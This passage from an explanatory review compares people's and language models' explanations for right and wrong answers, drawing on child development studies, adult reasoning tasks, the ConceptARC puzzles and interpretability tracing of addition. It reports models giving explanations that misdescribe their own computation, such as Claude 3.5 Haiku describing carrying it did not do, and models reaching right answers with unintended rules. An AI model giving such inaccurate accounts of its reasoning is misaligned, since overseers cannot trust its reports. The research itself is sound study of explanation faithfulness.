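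Another study in the monograph does use four levels. Seventy children watched television advertisements, and the researchers rated their replies as complete incomprehension, simple description, partial understanding, or full understanding. Nine of the 23 five-year-olds (about 40 percent) and 14 of the 20 six-year-olds (70 percent) could explain what an advertisement was about. This scale is closer to the GPT-4 categories, but it measures understanding as a whole and does not compare an answer with the reason for it.

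The children's results are much more informative about right answers. Sergienko and colleagues gave two sets of tasks to 60 children, half of them aged three to four and half aged five to six. The scoring for one set, which came from the United States, counted only the answers, but the researchers also recorded the children's reasons. The table converts the researchers' percentages into numbers of children, out of 30 in each age group.

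| What the child had to work out | Ages 5–6: right | Of these, explained | Ages 3–4: right | Of these, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What someone will do, given what they know | 21 | 16 | 11 | 7 |
| What someone with a false belief will do or think | 25 | 23 | 11 | 7 |
| How someone feels, given the situation | 20 | 18 | 7 | 5 |
| How someone feels, given what they believe | 23 | 18 | 11 | 8 |
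| How someone feels, given a false belief | 19 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| What someone wrongly thinks another person believes (story 1) | 19 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| The same (story 2) | 13 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| All seven tasks | 140 | 95 | 59 | 29 |

The older children could not explain 45 of their 140 right answers (32 percent), and the younger ones could not explain 30 of their 59 (51 percent). The rate depended heavily on the task. Among the older children, 2 of the 25 who solved the simple false-belief task could not explain their answer, compared with 13 of the 19 who worked out a feeling based on a false belief.

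Guessing probably accounts for some of these answers. Several questions in the Russian set offer only two options, such as whether a character is happy or sad. Sergienko and colleagues partly intended the middle score to identify children who had guessed. The younger children's results on the last two stories look like luck, since only one of their 15 right answers came with a reason.

Some children may also have understood more than they could put into words. In two nearly identical tasks, children had to infer from where someone was looking which sweet a boy wanted, or which boy a girl would give her flower to. In the flower task, fewer children gave a full explanation and more gave a right answer without one. The researchers conclude that the flower task's content is harder to explain verbally.

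### Is a right answer enough to show understanding?

Developmental psychologists have argued about this question for decades. A famous case is the conservation task, which Jean Piaget devised to study children's logical thinking. Simply Psychology's *Conservation In Psychology* describes the classic version, in which an adult pours water from a short, wide glass into a tall, narrow one and asks whether the amount is still the same. At around age seven, children start to understand that the amount has not changed.

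A child may answer "the same" but be unable to say why. Psychologists who accept the answer alone will sometimes credit a lucky guess, but those who also require a reason, such as that nobody added or removed any water, will sometimes fail a child who understands but lacks the words. The choice of standard would matter for GPT-4 too, because only eight of its 19 right answers came with implicit or explicit logic.

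Charles Brainerd defended the more lenient standard in the 1970s and was still defending it in 1990, in an exchange about transitive inference. *Transitivity Judgments, Memory for Premises, and Models of Children's Reasoning* (Chapman and Lindenberger, 1992) describes that exchange from the opposing side. The inference follows the rule that if stick A is longer than stick B, and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C. Reyna and Brainerd argued that a child can fully master this rule without being able to articulate it. In their view, asking for a justification places an extra demand on the child and reveals no more about the quality of the child's thinking than the pattern of answers does.

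Chapman and Lindenberger reply that the children's explanations showed differences in reasoning that could not be seen from their answers. In an earlier experiment, they gave children two versions of a length or weight problem. In one, the objects stood in order of size, so a child could answer from position alone. In the other, position gave no clue. Children who answered correctly in the ordered version tended to say that A was longer because it was on the right. In the other version, they tended to say that A was longer than B and B was longer than C.

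Two other results were consistent with the children's explanations. The ordered version was much easier, and younger children could solve it. Adding more objects affected performance only in the version without the position clue, where a child had to keep each comparison in mind. So the children's explanations seem to have matched their methods, and a researcher who counted only right answers would have credited some children with a logical inference they had not made.

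Reyna and Brainerd objected that a child who uses the positions of the sticks may still understand transitivity, just as a person who uses a scratch pad to add numbers can still add. Chapman and Lindenberger replied that the ordered sticks are less like a scratch pad than a pile of objects, which a person can count without adding.

Both sides are partly right, because they measure different things. Chapman and Lindenberger themselves distinguish skill at drawing an inference from skill at justifying it to someone else, and they propose testing the first without relying on what the child says. A child who derives "A is longer than C" from the two comparisons must remember both, so among such children right answers should correlate with good memory. Brainerd and a colleague had found no such correlation, although 71 percent of the developmental researchers they surveyed expected one. Chapman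 and Lindenberger argue that a group can include both children who combine the comparisons and children who answer in another way, and that the latter can hide the correlation. Their data from 120 children in the first three grades fitted this account reasonably well.

Wrong answers can also mislead a researcher. JoVE, a publisher of science videos, describes a conservation experiment in which children saw one of two equal sets of objects rearranged. When the experimenter rearranged the objects on purpose, 12 percent of the children correctly judged that the sets were still equal, compared with 62 percent when a naughty toy bear did it by accident. The children may have interpreted the question differently when an adult had made the change deliberately. If so, some of those who failed knew the sets were still equal but were answering a different question.

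### Children who use a shortcut before they report it

A child can also give a good explanation that describes a method they didn't use. Siegler and Stern (1998), in *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, studied second graders solving problems that had a shortcut, such as 18 + 24 − 24. A child can add and then subtract, or notice that the 24s cancel and answer 18.

Siegler (2006), in *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights*, explains how the researchers told these methods apart. They filmed and timed each child, and asked after every problem how the child had solved it. They recorded a calculation if the child took at least eight seconds and visibly worked through all three numbers. They recorded the shortcut if the child answered within four seconds, showed no sign of calculating and reported none. Some children answered within four seconds and showed no sign of calculating,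 but said they had added and subtracted. The researchers called this the "unconscious shortcut" because four seconds was too short for the calculation the children described.

The study began with 39 children in Germany. Eight already used the shortcut in the first session, so the researchers followed the other 31 through seven more weekly sessions. Almost 90 percent of them used the shortcut before they reported using it. Solution times fell abruptly, from an average of 12 seconds on the three problems before a child's first unreported use of the shortcut to an average of under three seconds on that first use.

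About 80 percent of the children reported the shortcut within five problems of first using it, which suggests that they already had the words to describe it. In four of the sessions, one group practised only on problems with numbers that cancelled. On the three problems just before these children first reported the shortcut, they used it without saying so 80 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent over the whole experiment.

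"I added and subtracted" is a sound, structured explanation of why the answer is 18, but it doesn't describe what the child did. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly described carrying the 1 after reaching 95 by another route. An expert using the GPT-4 categories would probably call the child's explanation explicit logic, so Siegler and Stern's result shows that people's reasons for right answers can be unfaithful, but not that they are meaningless.

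Calling the shortcut "unconscious" is open to doubt, because a child might notice that the numbers cancel but still describe the method taught at school, thinking the adult wants to hear it. Siegler cites earlier evidence that children as young as five report their arithmetic strategies accurately. That makes the objection less likely, but unlike ordinary strategies, the shortcut can feel like cheating, so children may be less willing to report it.

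Siegler also offers a computer simulation of a possible mechanism. The program can report a strategy only when the number of times it has used the strategy, multiplied by the average time the strategy takes, passes a threshold. If the threshold were 9, for example, a 12-second calculation would be reportable from the first use, but a 2.5-second shortcut only from the fourth. The simulation's designers built it to reproduce these data, so its success shows that the mechanism could work, but not that children have it.

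Children who could report the shortcut had not necessarily mastered it. When the children who had practised on cancelling numbers returned a week after first reporting it, fewer than 35 percent used it on any of the first four problems, though more than 90 percent used it by the end of the session. In the last session, these children also used it more often than the other group did on problems where it gives the wrong answer.

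### Adults who are right

The best-known test of this kind for adults is the bat-and-ball problem. In one version, a park contains 140 people, all adults or children, and there are 100 more adults than children. How many children are there? Many people say 40, but then there would be 140 adults and 180 people in all. The correct answer is 20, because 120 adults and 20 children make 140.

A common theory held that people who get this problem right first think of the wrong answer and then correct it by reasoning. Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The Smart System 1*, tested this theory in seven studies. They made people answer quickly while holding a pattern in memory, which leaves little capacity for reasoning, and then let them reconsider. Many of those who ended with the right answer had already given it under pressure. If people can reach a right answer before they deliberately reason about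 it, they may have to construct their reasons afterwards. The main limitation is that time pressure reduces deliberation but may not eliminate it, and someone who has practised similar problems may need very little.

Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Adieu Bias*, used the same two-step method with 147 French speakers and also asked them for reasons. The participants solved bat-and-ball problems and two other kinds. In one, they had to guess a person's job from the composition of a group and not from a stereotype. In the other, they had to avoid judging two things together more likely than one of them alone. Halfway through each kind of problem, 70 participants read short explanations of the correct solution and the usual mistake. The other 77 solved the same problems without reading explanations.

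The training immediately raised the share of right answers under time pressure from 38 to 83 percent. In the control group, the share rose only from 33 to 39 percent. After the last problem of each kind, participants chose whether they had reached their final answer by doing the math, by guessing, by intuition or in some other way. Those who chose math or "other" then typed an explanation.

| | Trained group | Control group |
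|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 170 | 96 |
| Correctly justified | 105 (62%) | 64 (67%) |
| Not correctly justified | 65 (38%) | 32 (33%) |

Most right answers came with a correct justification, but a third or more did not, even in a sample where 92 percent had a university degree. Surprisingly, people who had just read three explanations of each problem did no better at justifying their right answers than people who had read none. The small difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. Each person answered three of these final questions, so the trained group gave at most 210 answers and the control group at most 231. Right answers with a correct justification made up about 50 percent of the trained group's answers and 28 percent of the control group's, while right answers without one made up 31 and 14 percent. Training therefore roughly doubled the share of both.

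These figures probably exaggerate how many people could not explain their answers, because anyone who clicked "I guessed" or "intuition" had no chance to type a reason, and some of them might have given a good one. Franiatte and colleagues collected the justifications only for exploratory purposes, and they warn that reasons given afterwards, with no time limit, can't show whether someone answered by intuition or by deliberate thought. Of the 147 participants, 95 had seen the original bat-and-ball problem before, though excluding them did not change the main conclusions.

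The menu of options also let people answer "I guessed", which GPT-4 was not offered. Someone who guesses the right answer and clicks that option has no argument for the answer, but has explained faithfully where it came from. Vzorin and colleagues asked GPT-4 only for explicit explanations of its choices, and it wrote some text every time. A fair comparison would have to offer the model the same four options, or make people write a paragraph even when they had no reasons to give.

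With that caution, the human evidence clearly shows that people, like GPT-4, can give right answers with poor explanations. Children and adults both give right answers with full explanations, thin ones or none. GPT-4 gave meaningless explanations for 5 of its 19 right answers (26 percent). That rate is not high compared with the shares of right answers that people left unexplained, although a missing explanation and a circular one are different faults.

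### Mistaken reasons for a preference

Two experiments suggest that adults can also be sincerely wrong about their own reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but the share of shoppers choosing each one rose from left to right: 12, 17, 31 and 40 percent. When asked for their reasons, the shoppers did not mention position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

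Critics object that no single shopper could have known about the effect of position, because it appears only across many people's choices. Position may also have worked indirectly. If shoppers examined the stockings from left to right and tended to favour the latest pair they had felt, a shopper who said "this one seemed softer" might have truthfully reported the last step in the choice without identifying what caused it.

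In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the trials, the experimenter used a magic trick to swap the photographs, handed over the one the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and about a quarter when suspicions they voiced afterwards were included. The rest of the time they explained a choice they had not made, and some cited features that only the rejected face had. The researchers named the effect "choice blindness".

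If someone explains their choice by citing an earring that the chosen face lacked, the explanation can't be faithful to the original choice. But the choice mattered little to the participants, and the faces in a pair could be fairly similar. Some people may have noticed the swap and been too polite to mention it. Others may have thought they were being asked what was attractive about the face in the photo they were holding.

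Neither experiment had a right answer, so neither can show whether good or bad explanations go with errors. They concern only faithfulness, and they show that people can give fluent reasons without access to the cause of a choice, as a language model can when it explains an answer it has already given. They don't show that people usually do this, because both experiments hid the real cause by design. The children who compared sticks had nothing hidden from them, and they seem to have described their methods accurately.

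### Orderly reasons for wrong answers

Peter Wason's selection task does have a right answer. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides are B, G, 3 and 8, and the rule is "If there is a B on one side, there is a 3 on the other." People are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule is true. Most pick B and 3. The right choice is B and 8, because only a B paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule.

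Wason and Evans (1975), in *Dual Processes in Reasoning?*, also tried a negative rule: "If there is a B on one side, there is *not* a 3 on the other." People still tended to pick B and 3, and this time they were right, because a B paired with a 3 would break the rule. They seemed to be choosing the cards that the rule mentioned, but they did not give that as their reason. They explained, correctly, that these cards could prove the negative rule false, but when the rule was positive they explained that the same cards could prove it true. Even people who had just given the correct reasoning for the negative rule then made the usual mistake with the positive one.

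This is close to an ideal test of whether an answer and its explanation share an origin. The choice stayed the same while the explanation changed to suit the rule, so Wason and Evans concluded that people were rationalizing choices they had made on other grounds. In *Rationalization in a Reasoning Task*, Evans and Wason (1976) gave different groups different supposed solutions, some of them wrong, and asked people to justify them. People confidently justified whichever solution they got. They did so on request, as GPT-4 did when it argued for second-best answers, so the result is little evidence of how people explain their own mistakes.

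Oaksford and Chater (1994) raised a serious objection to the answer key in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*. They argued that B and 3 are often the most informative cards for someone who treats the rule as a claim about the world and assumes that Bs and 3s are rare. To check whether eating a certain mushroom causes a rash, a doctor would sensibly examine people with the rash rather than everyone without one. If people approach the cards this way, their explanations may fairly describe a reasonable strategy that the key counts as wrong. GPT-4's explicit logic on the emotional intelligence test raises the same doubt.

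On either reading, adults can give clear reasons for answers that a test counts as wrong, as GPT-4 did in its two errors with explicit logic. There is much less human evidence for the other part of the claim, that all the remaining errors come with meaningless explanations and none with anything in between. Wason and Evans did not count incoherent explanations, and the children's test scored every wrong answer zero. When the people in Galvan-Sosa and colleagues' collection were wrong, they tended to give simple reasons without evidence, which is a kind of explanation that none of GPT-4's errors had.

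## How do models and people compare on the same task?

The evidence that people give right answers they can't explain comes from false-belief stories and bat-and-ball problems, while most of the evidence about models comes from exams and proofs. These tasks are too different for their rates to show whether people or models explain their answers better. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi labeled models' responses "human-like" or not, but they tested no people themselves. A fair comparison would give models and people the same questions and grade their explanations on the same scale. Few researchers have tried this, and the most thorough attempt used puzzles made of colored squares.

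### Puzzles with a rule to find

*Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the Santa Fe Institute, used the 480 puzzles in the ConceptARC collection. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and then a new grid. The solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to the new grid. The designers based the puzzles on 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside or top and bottom, and meant them to be easy for people. A solution counts as right only if every cell is correct.

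OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each attempted every puzzle twice, once as text, with a digit for each color, and once as an image. The models could run Python code and had to return a rule and a finished grid in the same reply. The human answers came from an earlier experiment, in which people recruited online saw the puzzles as images, drew their solutions with an editing tool and wrote down their rules.

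The reply format put the rule before the grid, so the models' rules are not purely after-the-fact explanations. But all three models could write a reasoning trace first, and they may have worked out both the rule and the grid there.

### Intended, unintended and incorrect rules

The researchers called a rule "correct-intended" if it matched the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind, "correct-unintended" if it worked on all the example pairs but missed that idea, and "incorrect" if it failed on the examples. All three kinds of rule were given for one puzzle, which shows a shape on a patterned background and has the shape alone as its solution.

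| Who | Rule, in short | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Take the shape that lies on top of the background and use it as the solution. | correct-intended |
| o3, with text | Find the one color missing from both the first row and the first column. Cut out the smallest rectangle that contains it and blank everything else inside. | correct-unintended |
| o3, with an image | Cut out the closed loop that is one cell thick, and fill the rest of the cutting with the grid's most common color. | incorrect |

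The second rule works on the examples because the shape's color happens not to appear in the first row or column. It would fail on a similar puzzle where the shape touched the top edge.

Other unintended rules relied on the digits that stood for colors. In one puzzle, o3 let the "largest" color overwrite another, because the color that mattered had the higher number in the examples. In another puzzle, the only plausible solutions were a line along the top or a line down the right side, so a rule that missed the intended pattern would still be right about half the time.

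### Right solutions with the wrong rule

With text input, o3 solved slightly more puzzles than people did, but the rules it gave for its correct solutions missed the intended idea more often than people's rules did. The last four columns of the table break down only the correct solutions.

| | Puzzles solved | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (images) | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |
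| o3 (text) | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (text) | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (text) | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |

About 27 percent of the right solutions from o3 and Gemini came with unintended or incorrect rules, compared with 19 percent of Claude's and 7 percent of people's. Beger and colleagues conclude that models are much more likely than people to miss the intended abstraction, and that judging models by accuracy alone can make them look better at abstract reasoning than they are.

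But the share of right solutions with an intended rule was almost the same for people, o3 and Gemini, and higher for Claude. The human advantage depends entirely on the 18.8 percent of right solutions whose rules the researchers could not classify, because the person wrote nothing, did not answer the question, or wrote something too unclear to judge. The next table gives the share of right solutions with a poor rule under three ways of treating these cases.

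| Treatment of unclassified rules | People | o3 | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as acceptable | 7.3% | 27.2% | 27.6% | 18.6% |
| Leave them out | 8.9% | 27.2% | 27.6% | 18.8% |
| Count them as poor | 26.1% | 27.2% | 27.6% | 19.7% |

If we count every unclear or missing rule as an unstructured explanation, and every unstructured explanation as poor, the gap between people and o3 shrinks from 20 percentage points to one, and Claude does better than people. (The published counts of human rules differ slightly from the published percentages and would put the middle figure for people at 9.9 percent.)

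The three treatments suit different questions. Someone who solved the puzzle but wrote an unclear rule may well have had the intended idea, so leaving out the unclassified rules is the most sensible way to estimate how often people are right for the wrong reasons. People then do better than all three models. The bottom row is more relevant to how often a right answer comes with an explanation that a reader could use, and there people have no clear advantage. The comparison is also a little unfair to people, because the models had to fill in a field for the rule.

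The comparison also depends on whether an unintended rule counts as a wrong reason. A few examples always fit more than one rule, and any rule that fits all of them is a legitimate inference. "Intended" means that the rule matches the one the designers had in mind. If only incorrect rules count as wrong reasons, the rates are 6 to 9 percent for the models and 4 or 5 percent for people, so most of the difference between models and people is in which workable rule they found.

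### Digits for the models, pictures for the people

The models' best results came from text, where colors were written as digits, while people saw only images. Some of the models' shortcuts were therefore unavailable to people, who can't tell from a picture that magenta has a higher number than blue. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might use similar shortcuts if they saw the digits, which nobody has tested. They argue that either way, their results count against treating high scores on this text format as evidence of human-like abstraction, as other researchers had done.

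People saw the puzzles as images, so the closest comparison is with models that were also given images. In that format, 30 percent of o3's right solutions had unintended or incorrect rules, about the same as with text. The figures were 39 percent for Claude and 21 percent for Gemini, but these rates are very uncertain because the two models solved only 33 and 28 puzzles. For o3, at least, the digits in the text version don't seem to explain the whole gap with people.

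Labeling the rules required judgment. When four annotators independently labeled the same 192 rules, any two agreed on 85 percent on average, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70. The 15 percent disagreement is larger than the share of people's rules that counted as unintended or incorrect, so that share could be off by a large factor. The annotators could probably also guess who had written many of the rules, because people more often used words such as "shape" and "object", while the models more often used "cell", "row" and "pixel".

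### Rules for wrong solutions

In the GPT-4 study, answers with explicit logic were right 67 percent of the time, less often than GPT-4's answers overall. In the ConceptARC data, which include hundreds of wrong solutions, the best explanations were clearly associated with right answers. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages for text input.

| Rule | o3: solutions right | Gemini: solutions right | Claude: solutions right |
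|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 264 of 275 (96%) | 210 of 221 (95%) | 212 of 276 (77%) |
| Unintended | 76 of 137 (55%) | 57 of 105 (54%) | 25 of 70 (36%) |
| Incorrect | 23 of 65 (35%) | 23 of 147 (16%) | 24 of 102 (24%) |

Part of the link between explanations and answers is automatic, because anyone who applies the intended rule correctly gets the right grid. The ConceptARC labels record whether the stated rule is correct for the puzzle, while the GPT-4 study graded only how clearly an explanation presented its logic. This difference in grading may explain much of the difference in results.

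Unintended rules also matter in practice. They fitted every example, but the table shows that o3's and Gemini's led to the right solution only a little more than half the time.

A reader could not have caught most of o3's errors by checking its rules against the examples. Of its 117 wrong solutions, 72 (62 percent) came with a rule that worked on every example. The share was 50 percent for Claude and 31 percent for Gemini. These errors are well argued in the looser sense that the rule fits everything the solver had seen. Claude's figure is somewhat inflated, since about 20 of its "wrong" grids were correct but in a format the scoring did not accept.

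We can't make the same calculation for people, because the original experimenters did not keep people's rules for wrong solutions. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026), which covers similar puzzles, reports that people's errors can often be traced to plausible hypotheses about the rule. If so, people's wrong solutions may often come with sensible explanations too, but this finding is not a rate that we can compare with o3's 62 percent.

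Models given the puzzles as images sometimes showed the opposite mismatch, with the right rule but the wrong answer. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0 percent of the puzzles but solved only 29.2 percent, and in about 94 of the 480 cases it stated the intended rule but gave a wrong grid. Gemini stated the intended rule for 23.5 percent and solved 5.8 percent, and Claude stated it for 14.4 percent and solved 6.9 percent. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place.

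Beger and colleagues also checked whether each rule described the grid the model had produced. It did in more than 90 percent of cases for every model, with text and with images, which they take as a sign that the rules generally reflect the models' reasoning. For o3 with images the figure was 97.4 percent, even though a fifth of its replies combined the intended rule with a wrong grid, so the raters must have forgiven slips in applying the rule. A match shows that the explanation supports the answer, but it is weaker evidence that the explanation is faithful, because a model could find the grid in one way and describe it with a different rule that fits equally well.

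For o3 and Gemini, the explanations were also less stable than the answers. The researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times each, as text and without Python. o3 was either right all three times or wrong all three times on 81 percent of them, but its rule got the same label all three times on only 54 percent. Gemini's figures were 73 and 56 percent. Claude's answers were about as unstable as its rules, at 52 and 54 percent. Disagreement between annotators must account for some of the changes in the labels, but two runs of the same model matched on only 66 to 71 percent of labels on average, compared with 85 percent for two annotators reading the same text. So the rule in one reply does not reliably predict how the model will explain the same puzzle next time, although the overall rates hardly changed between runs.

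### Do newer models still use shortcuts?

Nobody appears to have labeled the rules of any model newer than the three in the study. A high score would limit how often a model could be relying on shortcuts that fail. o3's unintended rules led to a wrong solution 45 percent of the time. If a newer model's unintended rules failed equally often and it scored 95 percent, it could have used them on at most about 11 percent of puzzles. But a stronger model may find shortcuts that work more often, and those could not be detected from its score.

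Beger and colleagues ran an experiment that bears indirectly on this question, using GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models. They took two related collections of grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2, and replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "&" and "#", which leaves the logic of every puzzle unchanged. The model's average score fell from 79 to 65 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23 to 15 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers suggest that training on such puzzles has fitted the model to the digits, and that it may be using numerical shortcuts. It may also have had less practice reading grids of punctuation. The rules it wrote for the puzzles could help separate these explanations, but the researchers compared only the scores.

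### Eleven early models and 73 children

van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, gave the same tests of understanding other minds to eleven models and to Dutch and international schoolchildren. The models included GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, all now obsolete. Thirty-seven children aged 7 to 8 took two tests that asked for reasons. Another 36, aged 9 to 10, took a test with only true-or-false questions.

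In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a ball in her box and leaves, and Anne moves it to her own basket. The closed question is where Sally will look for the ball, and the open question is "Why?" The other test that required reasons was the Strange Stories, which includes a version of the story about the girl who hoped for a rabbit.

The researchers scored answers and explanations separately. A right answer earned one point, and two expert raters agreed on zero to two points for the reason. This improves on the Russian scale, which gave a wrong answer zero whatever the child's reason. But the researchers then added the points and reported only one score per test. A total of two out of three could mean a right answer with a partly appropriate reason or a wrong answer with a perfect reason, and a study of mismatches has to distinguish these cases.

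van Duijn and colleagues did compare closed with open questions and found "no signal" of a difference, because the models that struggled with one kind also struggled with the other. That is a finding about models, not about individual answers. Suppose a model answers questions 1 to 5 correctly and gives good reasons only for questions 6 to 10. It scores 50 percent on both kinds of question, yet every right answer has a poor reason and every wrong answer has a good one.

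The procedure also limits what the separate ratings could show. Four of the models could only continue a text and often rambled, so on the Sally-Anne test the researchers inserted the correct answer before asking "Why?" These four therefore never had to explain a mistake, while the other seven saw their own answers. In the Strange Stories, the open question was about the character's motive, and a model could answer it without having seen its own reply to the closed question.

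GPT-4 did best overall, with a near-perfect score on the Strange Stories. It beat the children on most of the material but fell well below them on an unfamiliar version of the harder Sally-Anne task, which asks what one character thinks another believes. The children averaged only 0.45 out of 1 on the simpler task and 0.225 on the harder one. The researchers think that typing was difficult for seven-year-olds and that having to give a reason made the test more demanding. The models had no trouble typing, so part of the difference in scores may reflect skill at writing explanations. The item-by-item ratings are public, so anyone could count right answers with poor reasons for the children and the seven models that explained their own answers.

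### Everyday situations and errors that come back

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, June 2026) comes closer to supplying the missing half of the comparison, people's explanations of their wrong answers. In the study, 142 people and 25 models filled a gap in short scenarios by choosing between two options. In one scenario, Ali turns on the stove while the soup is on the table, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The correct answer is "colder", but most people chose "warmer". People got 71 percent of the items right overall, compared with 87 percent for GPT-5.2 and 90 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

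The same items tended to be hard for people and models, but the most accurate models were not the most similar to people. Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model that was right only 53 percent of the time, predicted people's accuracy on individual items better than GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek-R1.

To find out whether people were guessing, Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group and later repeated the questions they had got wrong. People's scores on the first and second showings correlated at 0.60, and getting a question wrong the first time multiplied the odds of getting it wrong again by 3.8. They conclude that random guessing can't fully explain the errors.

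People's errors recurred when they were retested, as they should if some wrong answers come from clear reasoning with unusual criteria. Vzorin and colleagues proposed this explanation for GPT-4's errors but could not test it. However, people met the repeated questions in the same session, so some may have remembered their first choice and stuck to it. The description of the retest is also unclear. It gives the size of the second group as 70 in some places and 49 in another. And if the researchers repeated only the questions people had got wrong, they would have had no other questions to compare them with when calculating the odds.

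Some of the recurring "errors" look like reasonable answers. In one item, Ali throws a bowling ball that is close to him, and the question is whether the ball is then close to him or far away. The keyed answer is "close to", presumably because bowling balls are heavy, but fewer than one person in ten chose it. In another, Ali bumps a wine glass and the wine spills on the floor. The keyed answer is that the glass is on the floor, but nearly three quarters of people said it was on the table. Someone could give the same "wrong" answer twice and have a sound reason for it both times.

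Other results suggest that people's answers can depend on details they would be unlikely to mention. With a third group of 175 people, Studdiford and Lupyan changed a single irrelevant word. People did fairly well when stew was on the table, were near chance with rice and were usually wrong with broth, although the correct answer was always "colder". In an earlier Gemma model, the researchers took the components with the most influence on its answers and replaced their activity with the activity that a changed word produced. Irrelevant changes, such as "painting" to "statue", shifted the answer more than changes that should have reversed it, such as "North" to "South". They argue that people and models both match patterns rather than apply an abstract model of the situation. But the influential components predicted people's accuracy no better than randomly chosen components, at least in the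 main set of scenarios, so the link between people and models is looser than this argument suggests.

A year earlier, the same researchers reported in a conference abstract, *Wrong for the Right Reason?* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2025), that models sometimes answered questions about everyday situations correctly for the wrong reason. In other cases, the models made drastic mistakes by applying the wrong model of the situation, often in the same way people do. The abstract doesn't report how often either happened.

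After the second showing in the 2026 study, people wrote a short justification of their choice, and the larger models also had to justify theirs. The justifications include people's reasons for answers that a test counts as wrong, which the ConceptARC data lack, and models' reasons on the same items. The study's main results cover only accuracy and don't grade the justifications. Raters could grade both sets on the same scale, without seeing the answer key or knowing who wrote each justification. They could then count how many wrong answers from people and from models came with a coherent reason.

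## Why would an answer and its explanation come apart?

There are at least four possible accounts of how a language model's answers and explanations are related. The model may produce its answer by one process and its explanation by another, as Vzorin and colleagues suggested of GPT-4. It may have to defend an answer it has already given. Its training may have rewarded right answers regardless of the text before them. Or hard questions may make both the answer and the explanation worse, with no other connection between the two. Several of these accounts can be true of the same model, but they lead to different predictions about right and wrong answers.

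### Separate processes

The best direct evidence for separate processes comes from simple addition. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. They trained a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the first. Its 30 million units, called features, often stand for something a person can name, such as "this number ends in 9". They then mapped which features influenced which others as the model worked out the sum, and found two parallel paths.

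| Step | Rough-size path | Last-digit path |
|---|---|---|
| Read the second number | something near 57 | a number ending in 9 |
| Combine it with the first | something near 36 plus something near 60 | ending in 6 plus ending in 9 |
| Result | the sum is near 92 | the sum ends in 5 |

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The rough path's estimate can differ from the true sum by up to four and still lead to the same answer.

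When the researchers asked for its method, the model described carrying instead (6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, add the tens). They also traced how it got 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before. The explanation is sound and partly true, since the model did use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5, but the researchers found no sign that it carried the 1.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. A model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which presumably describe carrying. It learns to add through many small adjustments that make its answers more accurate. Nothing in this training requires the explanation to match the method the model uses.

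The researchers confirmed by intervention that the last-digit features affect what the model writes. The "6 plus 9" feature is also active when the model completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998 instead.

Other models also seem to add differently from how schools teach it. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models that represent numbers as points on a helix, which combines a repeating cycle with a steady rise. They propose that the models add by manipulating positions on the helix, much like adding hours by turning the hands of a clock.

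The tracing method used on Claude 3.5 Haiku gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Even then it captured a small fraction of what the model does, so it could have missed a carrying step. The researchers also traced how the model produced 95 but not how it produced the sentence about carrying. The example therefore shows an explanation that misdescribes the computation, but not how the model produced that explanation. Nobody appears to have repeated the exercise on a leading model of 2026.

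If a model uses separate processes to answer and to explain, its right answers should often come with sound explanations of a method it didn't use. Other right answers should come with poor explanations, because a model can be better at a task than at describing it. Wrong answers should occur where the answering method fails, whether or not the model can explain the correct method.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) identified one such point of failure in *The Lookahead Limitation*. The models they tested look only one digit ahead when they add. In 147 + 255, the first digit of the sum depends on whether the tens carry. The tens digits give 4 + 5 = 9, which does not carry, but the units give 7 + 5 = 12, which adds 1 to the tens and makes them carry. The sum is 402, but a model that looks no further than the tens could start its answer with a 3.

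A fully separate explaining process would then describe the carrying correctly and arrive at 402, contradicting the answer. Models sometimes contradict themselves this way, as InstructGPT did about the two men's birth years. But InstructGPT's after-the-fact explanations nearly always supported its answers, including the many wrong ones, so the process that wrote them must have taken the answers into account.

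### Defending an answer already given

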